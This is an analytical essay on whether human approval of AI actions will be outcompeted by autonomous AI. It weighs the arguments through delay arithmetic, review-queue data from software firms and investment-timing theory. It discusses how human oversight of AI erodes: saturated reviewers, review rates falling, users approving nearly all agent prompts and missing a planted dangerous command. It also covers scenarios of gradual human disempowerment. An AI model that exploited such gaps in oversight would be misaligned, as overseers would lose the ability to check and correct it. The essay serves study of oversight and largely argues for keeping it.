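# Does Machine Speed Win Where Slow Strategic Judgment Is Rewarded?

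## The claim that human approval is too slow to survive competition

Human-approved AI is an AI system whose consequential actions take effect only after a person approves them. Some writers on AI argue that companies, armies and governments that use it will lose to rivals that let AI act alone, because people take too long to approve its actions. The argument is easy to accept for a trading program that spots a mispriced share but must wait for a trader's approval, since the price may move before the trader finishes reading. It is much less obvious for a company board that spends a week considering a merger proposed by its AI system. The deal will take months to negotiate and clear with regulators, and the company will need years to find out whether it was a good one, so the week may make almost no difference.

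Approval delay is the time between an AI system's proposal and a person's decision on it. The decision cycle is the whole time from noticing a situation to seeing the result of acting on it, including approval. In a hypothetical trade, if a program needs a millisecond to find the trade, the trader needs two seconds to approve it, and the exchange needs another millisecond to fill it, approval delay makes up 99.9 per cent of the decision cycle. If a hypothetical merger takes two years from first proposal to visible results, and the board spends a week of that deciding whether to approve it, approval delay makes up about 1 per cent.

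The definition of human-approved AI requires approval only for "consequential" actions. A system can search databases, run simulations and draft contracts without approval and still count as human-approved, as long as a person approves any order, signature or attack first.

The argument also uses the idea of selection, which comes from biology. Here it means the process by which better-performing kinds of AI or organisation grow, survive or attract imitators more than others do. Human-approved AI can lose ground this way without any firm going bankrupt, because firms may copy faster rivals by dropping human sign-off. The most sweeping version of the argument, the uniform selection claim, is that approval delay puts human-approved AI at a disadvantage in every competitive domain, so autonomous AI displaces it in all of them.

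### Main statements of the claim

In an early safety proposal, Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested in 2011 that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the driving to the user. He called this "tool" AI. An "agent" AI does the same calculation and then carries out the highest-scoring action itself. Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tool AIs would lose out to agent AIs, for an economic reason and a technical one.

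The economic reason is partly speed. A person who checks every action becomes the slowest step, and by Amdahl's law that step limits the gain from speeding up the others. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a high-frequency trading system, better software can at most double the system's speed. Gwern adds that a firm may replace the human to save money, even with an AI that is worse in other respects, and that people eventually introduce more errors than they catch. He cites airline accidents, which he attributes overwhelmingly to human error, and advanced chess, in which human-computer teams increasingly lost because of the human's mistakes.

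Gwern's technical reason is that agents also learn better. An agent can do anything a tool can do, since it can decline to act, so given enough data it should match or beat the tool. A system that chooses which examples to study, or how long to compute, also gets more out of the same resources. This is a good argument against confining AI to answering questions, but a much weaker one against requiring human approval, because most of the choices Gwern describes happen inside training or computation, where nobody needs to approve anything. A system could pick its own training data and still wait for approval before buying a company. The exception is learning by trial in the world, where each experiment may itself be a consequential act, so approval slows learning as well as action.

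Gwern accepts that regulation, unusual situations, fear of rare disasters and worry about many systems failing at once may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but he insists that "the pressure will always be there".

Later writers moved the argument from trading floors to management and government. Andrew Critch's story of a "Production Web", in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, begins with competing companies that sell management software. The software first recommends more profitable decisions, and managers then find they can automate almost their whole job by letting it direct their staff. At this first step, the software is attractive because it is profitable and convenient, and speed is hardly a factor.

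*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) extends the argument to strategic decisions. In a story that Hendrycks labels hypothetical, AIs eventually make the decisions now reserved for chief executives and politicians. Overseers check the outputs carefully at first, but after months or years in which they find nothing to correct, companies remove the checks "in the name of efficiency". Companies and countries that resist delegating to AIs lose to those that do it. Hendrycks argues that they delegate because AIs are cheaper, more efficient and more reliable than human labour, so cost and quality matter at least as much as speed in his account.

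He bases the process formally on three conditions from the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals must vary, later versions must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. AI systems plausibly meet all three, since developers build many different systems, base new ones on old ones and copy whatever succeeds. But the conditions don't determine which trait spreads. They would also hold in a market where customers, insurers or courts favoured systems that required human approval, and there human-approved AI would spread faster. The case against human approval therefore has to rest on facts about particular markets and conflicts.

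Hendrycks does make one argument from speed that applies to slow decisions. Microprocessors run at least a million times faster than neurons, he reasons, so a machine mind might get the equivalent of 11 days of thought for every second that passes, and a human would have almost no chance against it in a high-stakes negotiation. This argument concerns how much thinking goes into a decision, however long the decision takes. It doesn't simply favour autonomous AI over human-approved AI, because an AI adviser can do 11 days' worth of thinking before a board meets, even if the board must then approve its advice. The human-approved system falls behind only if the negotiation speeds up so much that each exchange needs an answer before a person can give one.

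*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the clearest statement of the claim about firms. It describes how people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any sudden seizure of power by machines. The paper expects AI systems to make "better and faster decisions" about investments, supply chains and the allocation of resources, and concludes that companies with strict human oversight would likely be at a significant disadvantage, potentially to the point of becoming uncompetitive. It adds that AI systems can be copied cheaply and work without rest, and that regulation burdens human labour more heavily than AI. For states, it lists first-mover advantages in diplomatic strategy, military applications and economic planning. The conclusion about strict oversight is a forecast, given without measurements of such firms. The paper also groups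 better decisions with faster ones, although a rival that picks better mergers gains a great deal, while one that merely decides a week sooner may gain nothing.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, comes closest to arguing from speed alone. It says that efforts to maintain oversight only confirm that "the pace of commerce outstrips human comprehension", and that replacing human managers comes to seem inevitable because any other course brings immediate economic disadvantage. Once AI-managed operations set the tempo, other firms need more AI just to keep up. But the paper also appeals to cost, since it says people justify each step by "time saved or costs reduced". It describes the losers as those who refuse to rely on AI to guide their decisions, yet a board that takes AI advice and then votes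 on it does rely on AI. Part of the argument is therefore about abstaining from AI, which is a different policy from requiring human approval of what it does.

Two papers repeat the claim for government and law. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) imagines a state in which human deliberation comes to look like a disadvantage next to algorithmic speed, until people keep their votes and formal authority but little real power. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues more practically that oversight is hard to carry out when agents work at superhuman speed and scale. It adds that even where oversight is possible, it can still be expensive and undermine the purpose of buying an agent that operates on its own.

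The four best-known statements of this claim are by Gwern, by Hendrycks alone, by Kulveit and his co-authors, and by Hendrycks with Schmidt and Wang. None of them rests on speed alone. Their arguments from cost or quality would hold even if people could approve proposals instantly, and would apply to mergers as readily as to share trades. These works therefore don't show that delay in itself is fatal.

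Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take the opposing view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They treat the invention of AI methods, the building of products, adoption, and diffusion through society as separate stages, and they expect the economic effects to arrive slowly. As the critical reply *AI is Not Normal Technology* summarises their position, they also expect control to stay mainly with people and organisations, and a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI. If they are right, approving what AI does will be a large part of paid human work, and it would be odd to treat it as a leftover source of delay.

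### The five premises

The uniform selection claim is the conclusion of an argument with five premises:

1. Human approval adds material delay to the decision cycle.
2. That delay lowers performance in every competitive domain.
3. The person who approves does not improve decisions enough to make up for the delay.
4. Lower performance leads to displacement: the weaker performer shrinks, fails or copies its rivals.
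5. No arrangement keeps human authority without the delay.

For a given domain, let *c* be the loss per decision from approval delay, and let *g* be what the approver adds by catching errors or supplying knowledge that the AI lacks. Human-approved AI does worse than an otherwise identical autonomous system when *c* is greater than *g*. Premises 1 and 2 together imply that *c* is positive in every domain, and premise 3 implies that *g* is smaller than *c*. Premise 4 implies that this shortfall leads to displacement, and premise 5 rules out cutting *c* to nearly zero while people stay in charge.

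The first premise is about how long approval takes, which is easy to confuse with how many proposals need approval. Review capacity is the number of proposals that a person or committee can properly examine in a given time. Suppose a reviewer can examine 20 proposals a day and receives 200. If she examines each one properly, 1,800 proposals are waiting after ten days, which is 90 days of work, and the delay keeps growing. She can avoid the delay only by approving proposals without properly examining them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this kind of overload oversight saturation and warns that it can set in unnoticed, well before anything visibly fails. A board considering a single merger does not have this problem, though it may still take a long time to examine the deal thoroughly. Reviewers' inability to keep up with thousands of small actions is therefore little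 evidence that they cannot handle a few large ones.

The second premise is the easiest to refute because it contains the word "every". A single competitive domain where a delay of the usual length does no harm, or where waiting helps, is enough to disprove it.

Even where delay is costly, approval may be worth having. Suppose a company considers 50 acquisitions, and waiting for board approval costs it $0.5 million on each, or $25 million in all. If the board stops one deal that would have lost $40 million, approval leaves the company $15 million better off. If the board stops only one such deal in every 100, the delays cost $50 million to save $40 million, and the company would have done better without approval. So the third premise depends on how often approvers catch serious errors that the AI misses, and that rate can fall over time. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push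 Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that extended use of AI erodes the skills that reliable oversight requires. They blame current design practice for much of this decline and propose interfaces and working routines to counteract it.

*g* could also be negative, as Gwern thinks happened in chess, where the human partner ended up making the team worse. Human-approved AI would then lose even in a domain where delay does no harm, because people judge worse than machines, and faster approval would not help. Autonomous AI could therefore in principle displace human-approved AI everywhere even if the uniform selection claim, which is about delay, were false.

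Even if human approval makes an organisation perform worse, it does not follow that competitors will displace it. Many organisations underperform for decades but survive because a monopoly, a legal mandate or a border protects them. Customers and regulators may also insist on a human signature from every competitor, in which case all of them bear the same delay and none gains from it. Hendrycks allows that economic and global coordination could thwart selection, though he calls the coordination required unprecedented. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual-disempowerment scenarios, finds that they also assume uninterrupted technological progress in AI. Selection takes time, during which wars, crashes or new laws can change what it rewards.

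As for the fifth premise, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) observes that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to alter objectives, rules and authority. They can do the same with AI through a standing rule, which a person approves in advance and which lets the system act without asking again. A trading firm that sets position limits in the morning controls the afternoon's trades without delaying any of them. If such rules work, the trader's two-second delay is a poor reason to expect the end of human authority, because the firm can drop the keypress and keep the limits. But a rule written in advance can miss an important case, and *Regulating AI Agents* points out that emergency kill switches and rollbacks may fail with agents that operate in novel situations, and that some consequential actions cannot be reversed.

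### What survives if delay hurts only in some domains

If delay lowers performance in some competitive domains but not in others, the uniform claim is false, but a weaker one can still be true. The weaker claim is that human-approved AI will give way to AI that acts alone where delay lowers performance more than the approver's judgement raises it, where poor performers lose their place, and where no standing rule or similar device can remove the delay. In other domains, approval delay gives no reason to expect this. The weaker claim could apply to the trading program but not the merger and still be important, since some of the domains it covers may be ones where mistakes kill people.

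Human approval might become a disadvantage in slow contests as well as fast ones, in two ways. First, Kulveit and colleagues argue that economic power shapes politics and culture, which in turn reshape the economy, so a firm that wins a fast contest by removing people could use the proceeds to win slow ones. Second, if AI-run operations set the pace, as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect, firms that once had a week to think might no longer have it. Both are possible, but neither follows from the fact that a person is slower than a computer. The first requires that gains in fast contests carry over to slow ones, and the second requires that the slow parts of a merger, such as the regulator's review and the years of integration, speed up along with the software.

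## How much delay human approval adds

A company that stops requiring human approval saves only the time that approval took. Amdahl's law, the rule from computing that Gwern applies to trading systems, gives the exact speedup, which depends on how long everything else takes. Liang (2026) states the law for processors in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, a theoretical paper on human effort in AI-assisted work. If a share *p* of a job can run in parallel on *N* processors and the rest must run one step after another, the job speeds up by a factor of 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*N*). Adding processors never pushes the factor above 1/(1 − *p*), because the serial part takes as long as before.

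The same algebra works for approval. Let a decision cycle last *T*, and let approval take a share *a* of it. Without approval the cycle lasts (1 − *a*)*T*, so it runs 1/(1 − *a*) times as fast. Three hypothetical cases show how widely the result varies:

| Case | Cycle with approval | Cycle without approval | Gain in speed from removing approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 10-microsecond trade with a one-second human check | 1.00001 seconds | 0.00001 seconds | about 100,000 times |
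| A 270-day acquisition, including 10 days of board deliberation | 270 days | 260 days | about 4 per cent |
| The same acquisition after AI cuts the other 260 days to 26 | 36 days | 26 days | about 38 per cent |

The board takes ten days over the acquisition in both versions. Those ten days make up less than 4 per cent of the cycle at the old pace and 28 per cent at the new one. Pressure to drop approval can therefore grow as AI speeds up the other work, even if people get no slower. If the other 260 days fell to 2.6, a company without board approval would be nearly five times as fast as one with it.

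Removing approval saves the same ten days in both versions, so the percentages can mislead. For a single deal, ten days may be all that matters, but the percentage matters more to a company that makes one acquisition after another. In 1,080 days, it could complete four deals at the old pace, with or without board approval. At the new pace, it could complete 30 with approval and 41 without. If a company works on several deals at once, approval lengthens each deal without reducing the number completed, as long as the board keeps up. If the lawyers continue their checks while the directors deliberate, *a* includes only the days when everyone else is waiting for the board.

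### Thinking and waiting

The 38 per cent figure is correct only if AI makes everything in the other 260 days take a tenth of the time. People spend some of those days valuing the target company, reading its contracts and drafting terms, and others waiting for a regulator's review, the end of a legal notice period or the seller's reply. AI can speed up the analysis and drafting, but it has much less effect on the waits. Liang's examples of such waits include laboratory experiments, clinical trials, hardware installation and regulatory approval. Even if an AI could design a perfect drug in seconds, its developers would still wait years for the trial results. Factories also take time to build, and business partners often come to trust each other only after months of working together.

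Suppose that 60 of the 260 days are thinking and 200 are waiting. If AI makes the thinking ten times faster, the cycle takes 216 days with board approval and 206 without it, so removing approval makes it about 5 per cent faster, and this is still true if the thinking takes no time. In general, if approval takes *h* days, thinking *t* days and waiting *w* days, and AI makes the thinking *k* times faster, removing approval speeds up the cycle by a factor of 1 + *h*/(*w* + *t*/*k*). As *k* grows, this factor rises towards a limit of 1 + *h*/*w*. Faster thinking alone therefore can't make approval a large part of a cycle that is mostly waiting.

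Some of the waiting might shrink too. The seller replies slowly partly because its advisers have to think and its board has to approve, so it would reply sooner if it also automated. A regulator could use AI to analyse a merger in a week, but shortening a statutory notice period would require a change in the law. Concrete would still have to set, and doctors would still have to wait to see whether patients recovered. Domains where most of the waiting is for other people's decisions could therefore speed up a great deal, while domains that depend on construction or trials would speed up much less.

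Approval also includes some waiting. If the directors spend two days reading the proposal and eight days waiting for their next meeting, the company can remove most of the delay by holding the meeting earlier.

### Review queues

These calculations leave out the time a proposal waits while the reviewer handles earlier ones. The simplest queueing model has one reviewer who takes proposals in order of arrival, with exponentially distributed review times and gaps between arrivals. If *λ* proposals arrive a day and the reviewer can handle *μ*, the mean time from arrival to decision is 1/(*μ* − *λ*) days, provided *λ* is less than *μ*.

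If 5 items arrive daily, a reviewer who can handle 10 a day decides each one an average of 0.2 days after it arrives. At 9 arrivals a day the average delay is 1 day, and at 9.9 it is 10 days. Her review takes a tenth of a day in every case, and the rest is waiting. Going from 9 to 9.9 arrivals adds 10 per cent to her work but makes the delay ten times longer, because she has almost no spare time to clear the backlog after a busy day. If she could handle 11 items a day, the 10-day delay would fall to about 0.9 days.

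Slow domains mostly avoid this problem because few proposals arrive. A board that needs ten days to examine an acquisition can examine 36.5 a year. If it receives three a year, the average decision takes 10.9 days by the same formula, so the queue adds less than a day. But AI makes proposals easy to produce. With 30 proposals a year, the average decision would take 56 days, and with 36 it would take two years.

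A company can pay for and absorb only a few acquisitions a year, so it gains little by examining 36 candidates. It can ask the AI to rank them and send the board the top three. This keeps the queue short, but the AI then discards 33 proposals that no director has seen, and one of those might have been the best.

Large decisions also contain many small ones. After an acquisition, someone must decide which staff, contracts and computer systems to keep. If each choice needs separate approval, a queue forms again. Reviewers can approve choices in groups, as military reviewers sometimes do, or approve rules instead of individual actions.

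The number of approvals also depends on how reliable the AI is. Liang considers a project in which each step succeeds independently with the same probability. If that probability is 99 per cent, the chance of completing 100 steps without an error is 36.6 per cent. To keep at least an 80 per cent chance of no errors between checks, a person must check the work every 22 steps. At 99.9 per cent reliability, a check every 223 steps is enough, so a 1,000-step project needs about 4 checks instead of 45. As AI improves, each check takes up a larger share of a faster cycle, but the project needs fewer checks.

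### Measurements from software companies

Software development offers the best data on approval delay, because its tools record when someone proposes a change and when someone accepts it. A developer or an AI coding agent submits the change as a "pull request". Other people, and increasingly automated reviewers, can comment on it before someone merges it into the shared code.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked staff to use AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year, and they roughly did so in the tenth month. To estimate how much of the rise came from AI, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after they began using AI tools, and used colleagues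 whose AI use had not changed to account for company-wide trends. Their main estimate is that AI, at the usage seen in April 2026, raised a developer's output to about 1.5 times its earlier level.

The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Delays rose, as the queue formula would predict. He and colleagues measured the time from first commit (the first saved piece of work) to merge. Among pull requests that received written comments from a human reviewer, the cut-off for the slowest tenth rose from about 63 hours to a peak of about 114, then settled at around 73 in 2026.

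The company shortened the queue by sending less work through human review. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with written human comments fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The share with automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. A low average delay therefore doesn't necessarily show that people are keeping up, since they may have stopped looking at much of the work.

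He and colleagues found no sudden fall in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes declined slightly, and AI-written changes did not lead to a disproportionate number of bug fixes over the next two weeks. Perhaps the abandoned reviews had caught few serious errors, which would support the premise that approvers add too little to justify the delay. But these measures miss outages and code that gradually becomes harder to maintain. The company also had unlimited AI budgets and many new code repositories, and the researchers treat their estimates as an upper bound for the industry.

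Pull requests labelled as AI-written also took about 20 per cent longer to get from the first human review to the merge than other pull requests of similar size by the same developer in the same month, though they went through no more rounds of revision. The AI-written changes may have been more complicated in ways the data do not capture, so the comparison doesn't prove that AI authorship caused the delay.

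Review is limited elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines public AI projects at 224 organisations. People other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The rate for pull requests with signs of AI use was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but the gap disappears when the analysis weights by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific users account for it. Among people who run fleets of agents, the review rate fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024, before agents were in use, to below 30 per cent. Because their rate was already low, AI can't explain the whole difference between them and other developers. *On Autopilot?* (2026), another analysis of open-source projects, finds that most pull requests by people working with AI close without explicit review, and that they close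 faster on average than those by people alone or AI alone.

*For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (Russo, 2026) reports merge times for pull requests, using 33,596 that five coding agents submitted to public repositories between December 2024 and July 2025. Of those eventually merged, 57.7 per cent were merged within six minutes. Most of the fastest merges had no recorded review or comment, and some were automatic, so this figure doesn't show how quickly people can examine code. Merged pull requests that did receive a review or comment, from a person or a bot, took a median of 2.2 hours. If an agent needs 20 minutes to write a change and then waits 2.2 hours, removing the wait makes the cycle more than seven times as fast.

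Russo also finds that the wait depends heavily on the repository. About two-fifths of the variation in waiting time was between repositories, even after he adjusted for the agent, the pull request and the repository's visible features. Compared with an average repository, one that was one standard deviation slower had a typical wait about 2.8 times as long for an agent's pull request and 2.2 times as long for a human's. The cause is unclear from the data, but differences this large suggest that slow approvers could often become much faster without giving up approval.

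### Where the time goes after the code is written

Even a large speed-up at one stage of work may do little to increase final output. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, before AI use was so widespread. Adopting all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, raised commits (saved sets of code changes) by 180 per cent. But developers worked on only 50 per cent more projects and put out only 30 per cent more software releases.

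Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with further work, much of it human. If output at one stage grows by a factor *A*, output at the next grows by [*θA*^*ρ* + (1 − *θ*)]^(1/*ρ*). *θ* measures how strongly the next stage depends on the previous stage's output, and *ρ* equals (*σ* − 1)/*σ*, where *σ* is the elasticity of substitution. When *σ* is low, extra code does little to make up for a shortage of human work. When *σ* is 0.5, *ρ* is −1 and the formula becomes Amdahl's law, with *θ* in place of *p* and *A* in place of *N*.

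They estimate the elasticity *σ* at 0.25, which means the human stages limit output even more than Amdahl's law implies. If *θ* is one half, an unlimited supply of code would double output at the next stage under Amdahl's law, but would raise it by only about 26 per cent at the estimated elasticity.

This is strong evidence that human work limits how much software gets released, but weak evidence that approval is the limiting step, because people also decide what to build, fit the pieces together and launch the product. In the model, AI output is useless until a person has reviewed it (except where AI fully automates a stage), so it can't be used to test whether companies would release more by skipping review. Customers may also cause some of the delay. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps across four app marketplaces, but no increase in total use of new apps during their first three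 months. Either the extra apps were poor or people needed time to find them, and faster approval wouldn't fix either problem.

### How often people approve what an agent proposes

A coding agent may also ask for approval many times while it works. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an Anthropic announcement about its coding agent, reports that users approve 97 per cent of requests for permission to take an action such as running a command. When the agent presents a whole plan, they reject 39 per cent. Most commands are probably harmless, so even careful reviewers would approve most of them. But in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, participants blocked a planted dangerous command about 17 per cent of the time when it appeared early in a session, and about 5 per cent of the time after 50 or more earlier prompts.

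The 39 per cent rejection rate suggests that people pay more attention when an agent asks them about one large decision than about many small ones. That is encouraging for boards, which mostly decide on whole plans. The rate doesn't show that the rejections were right, since users may send a plan back because they have changed their minds or want to add a detail.

Anthropic also says that users of its automatic mode, in which software checks the agent's actions and blocks risky ones, submit about 25 per cent more pull requests. If the whole difference came from removing the prompts, approval would have taken a fifth of the cycle, since 1/(1 − 0.2) is 1.25. The true share is probably smaller, because those users chose the mode and may already have been more productive. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result.

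Experienced users seem to move away from approving each step while still supervising the agent. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, a news report on an earlier Anthropic study, describes users who let the agent work alone for longer but interrupt it more often when something looks wrong. An interruption delays only the work that worries the user, whereas a permission prompt delays everything until someone answers. But the user may notice the problem too late to stop it.

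### Applying the software figures to strategy

The software studies' most useful findings for strategy concern the number of proposals. When the reviewers at He's company received more proposals than they could examine, they took longer at first and then examined less. That response doesn't depend on the proposals being code, so the members of a board or a ministry will probably respond the same way if an AI sends them more proposals than they can examine.

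The studies contain much less evidence on how long it takes to review one large proposal properly. A programmer can often run automated tests on a change and learn within minutes whether it works, while directors have no such test for an acquisition. Liang puts product strategy among the hardest kinds of work to delegate, because the AI can't predict what people want and nobody can check the result automatically. He expects the human effort in such work to keep growing in proportion to the size of the task, however good the AI becomes. His paper has no field data, and he acknowledges that this result follows almost directly from its assumptions. But strategic proposals are harder to check than code changes, so a good review of one probably takes longer.

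A longer review can take up a smaller share of the cycle. The median wait in Russo's data, 2.2 hours, can be most of the time a small code change takes, whereas a ten-day board review is a small part of an acquisition that spends 200 days waiting for other people. Skipping approval therefore speeds up an acquisition proportionally less than a code change. It is also riskier for an acquisition, because a software team can often reverse a bad change the same day, while a company may never recover the money it spends on a bad acquisition.

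## When acting first pays and when waiting pays

A delay hurts a company only if acting sooner would have been better. The second premise of the uniform selection claim is that acting sooner is better in every competitive domain. Economists study the question with games of timing, in which each player chooses when to act and the payoffs depend partly on who acts first. Depending on the game, a slow player can lose almost everything or nothing.

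### Races, contests of endurance and followers

In a pre-emption game, the first to act takes a prize that later actors cannot get, so each player has a reason to move slightly before the other. Suppose two firms are considering a new machine that gets cheaper every year. Adopting it first is worth $2 million in year one, and that value rises by $2 million a year to $10 million in year five. The firm that adopts second gets $4 million, whenever it adopts. Both firms would like to be first in year five, but a firm that expects its rival to adopt then does better by adopting in year four, and the rival then does better by adopting in year three. The undercutting stops in year two, when adopting first and adopting second are both worth $4 million. *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) shows that the threat of pre-emption equalises two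 firms' profits, though the result does not generally extend to industries with more than two firms.

Neither firm in this example needs to react quickly, because both can see the price falling. A board that takes a month to approve a purchase can start a month earlier. Slow approval hurts a company when it can't foresee when it will need to act, for example if a competitor suddenly puts a division up for sale.

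Slow reactions can also encourage rivals to attack. Fudenberg and Tirole find that if the gain from pre-empting is small enough, both firms can hold off and adopt late, which is the best outcome they can share. The gain depends partly on how soon the other firm can follow. Suppose adopting early costs a firm an extra $3 million but earns it $1 million a month until its rival adopts too. If the rival follows after a month, the early adopter loses $2 million, so it prefers to wait. If the rival takes six months, the early adopter gains $3 million. A company known for slow approvals may therefore face moves that rivals wouldn't try against a faster one. However, an extra ten days of delay would earn the attacker only about $0.3 million more, which would change its decision only if it was already close to attacking.

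Patent races give more reason to worry about small delays. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues show in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that under some conditions a firm with an arbitrarily small head start can pre-empt its rivals. If the follower has no way to get ahead, it expects to spend money on research and still lose, so it gives up at once. A board that spends a week approving a ten-year research programme could then lose the whole prize. The result depends on whether the follower can leapfrog the leader, meaning reach a shorter expected time to discovery. If one lucky experiment can put the follower ahead, a week's lead is worth very little.

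A war of attrition rewards endurance instead. Two firms lose money in a market that can support only one of them, and the firm that stays longer gets it. Suppose each loses $10 million a month and the market is worth $100 million to the survivor. In the standard equilibrium between equally placed firms, each quits at random at a rate equal to the monthly loss divided by the prize, or 10 per cent a month. Staying another week costs a firm about $2.3 million and gives it about a 2.3 per cent chance of winning $100 million, which is also worth $2.3 million. A firm whose board takes an extra week to approve an exit therefore loses nothing on average. This is a counterexample to the second premise, but a limited one, because delay does lose money once the board learns that the rival has far more cash and will certainly outlast it. Each further week then costs $2.3 million with no chance of winning.

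A firm can sometimes do better by entering a market second. *Deciding Fast* (Shepherd, Mooi and colleagues, 2020) points out that a firm can often settle its doubts about a new market only by entering it, and that its rivals can then watch how customers respond and learn from its mistakes. The paper adds that this matters most for product launches with high research costs, and that later entrants can choose their technology more freely. A company that wants to follow loses nothing from slow approval before the pioneer's results come in. Afterwards, several followers may race to copy a success, and a company that approves projects slowly can lose that race.

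### The value of waiting

Waiting can pay even without a pioneer to learn from. Suppose a company can build a plant for $100 million. The plant is equally likely to be worth $150 million or $60 million, and the company will find out which in a year. It discounts money received a year from now at 10 per cent. If it builds today, the plant is worth $105 million on average, so the expected profit is $5 million. If it waits, it builds only if the plant turns out to be worth $150 million, so it makes $50 million half the time and nothing the other half. That averages $25 million in a year's time, or about $22.7 million today, which is more than four times the expected profit from building at once.

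Now suppose a rival takes the project during the year with probability *h*. Waiting is then worth (1 − *h*) × $22.7 million, which is more than $5 million as long as *h* is below 0.78. Below that threshold, the company should wait even if it is more likely than not to lose the project.

Strictly, *h* is the probability of losing the project if it is a good one, because the company wouldn't build a bad one. Suppose a well-informed rival takes 80 per cent of the good projects and none of the bad ones. Then *h* is 0.8, which is above the threshold, so the company should build immediately, even though the rival takes only 40 per cent of all projects.

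An autonomous AI facing the same choice should wait too. Being able to sign the contract today gains it nothing, and a board can spend weeks deciding without falling behind, since nobody should build before the year is over. Speed can matter once the news arrives. If the news is public and a rival's AI acts on it within a second, a company that needs ten days for approval will lose every good plant. Waiting is then worth nothing to that company, and it would do better to build today for an expected $5 million. The board could avoid the approval delay by using the year to approve a standing rule, such as an instruction to build if the test results exceed a certain level. This works only if the board can define good news before it arrives.

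The advantage of waiting also depends on irreversibility, meaning that the company can't get its money back if the plant proves bad. It would have spent $100 million on something worth $60 million. Suppose it could instead sell a bad plant for $96 million in today's money. Building at once would then have an expected profit of $23 million, slightly more than waiting. The two options break even at a sale price of about $95.5 million, so even a fairly small unrecoverable loss can justify a year's wait.

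The uncertainty in a real project rarely resolves all at once. In *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, McDonald and Siegel (1986) analysed irreversible projects whose benefits and costs change randomly over time. Their simulations show that, under reasonable assumptions, a company should wait until the benefits are twice the costs. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck later built a general theory of investment on the same idea, treating the chance to invest like an option to buy a share.

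The rule has a simple form when the investment cost is fixed. The company should invest once the ratio of the project's value to its cost reaches *β*/(*β* − 1), where *β* is the positive solution of

½*σ*²*β*(*β* − 1) + (*r* − *δ*)*β* − *r* = 0.

*σ* is the yearly volatility of the project's value, *r* is the interest rate, and *δ* is the yearly return the company gives up by not yet owning the project. With a volatility of 20 per cent and both *r* and *δ* at 4 per cent, *β* is 2, so the company should wait until the benefits are twice the cost. At a volatility of 40 per cent, it should wait until they are 3.7 times the cost. Greater uncertainty makes waiting more valuable because the company can still make a large gain if the project's value rises, and can avoid a loss by not investing if it falls.

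Rivals reduce the required ratio. If a rival may take the project at a constant yearly rate *λ*, the last term in the equation becomes *r* + *λ*. At 20 per cent volatility, the ratio falls from 2 to 1.33 if a rival arrives after five years on average (*λ* = 0.2), and to about 1.14 if the average is 11 months. Competition therefore removes most of the reason to wait, but the company still shouldn't invest as soon as benefits exceed costs.

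The same figures show how much approval delay costs once the ratio has reached its target. If a $100 million project has just become worth $200 million and there are no rivals, ten more days of approval cost at most about $0.11 million. With rivals arriving every five years on average, the company should invest when the project is worth $133 million, and ten more days cost at most $0.22 million out of an expected profit of $33 million. If the board stops even one bad project of this size in a hundred, it could easily save more than the delays cost.

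Companies often invest in stages, which gives them another reason for caution. In *Time to Build, Option Value, and Investment Decisions*, Majd and Pindyck (1987) studied projects that take time to build and that a company can reconsider along the way. They found that even moderate uncertainty about the finished project's value could lead to gross over-investment if the company invested whenever expected benefits exceeded costs. An AI system that applied this rule quickly and without error would still over-invest, and would do so sooner.

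The two theories have opposite implications when rivals and uncertainty are both present. *Preemption and Rent Dissipation with Multiple Investments* combines them in a model of two firms deciding when to invest in a randomly growing market, where each could pre-empt the other. If demand is volatile enough, or if the market's average growth rate is close to the risk-free interest rate, the only equilibrium is for both firms to wait and invest together at the date that is best for society. Otherwise the timing is worse for society, though across a broad range of realistic parameter values competition still does not use up the firms' profits.

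### When to stop deliberating

Waiting for the world to provide information is different from thinking harder about what a company already knows, but both raise the question of when to stop. Let *E*(*t*) be the expected profit from the best choice available after *t* days of deliberation, if the opportunity still exists. Let *h* now stand for the probability of losing the opportunity on any given day. Acting now is worth *E*(*t*), and thinking for one more day is worth (1 − *h*)*E*(*t* + 1). Another day is therefore worthwhile when

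*E*(*t* + 1) − *E*(*t*) > *hE*(*t* + 1).

The left side is the next day's expected improvement in the decision, and the right side is the next day's expected loss from delay. The company should stop deliberating when the loss exceeds the improvement. The right side can also include other losses from delay, such as interest.

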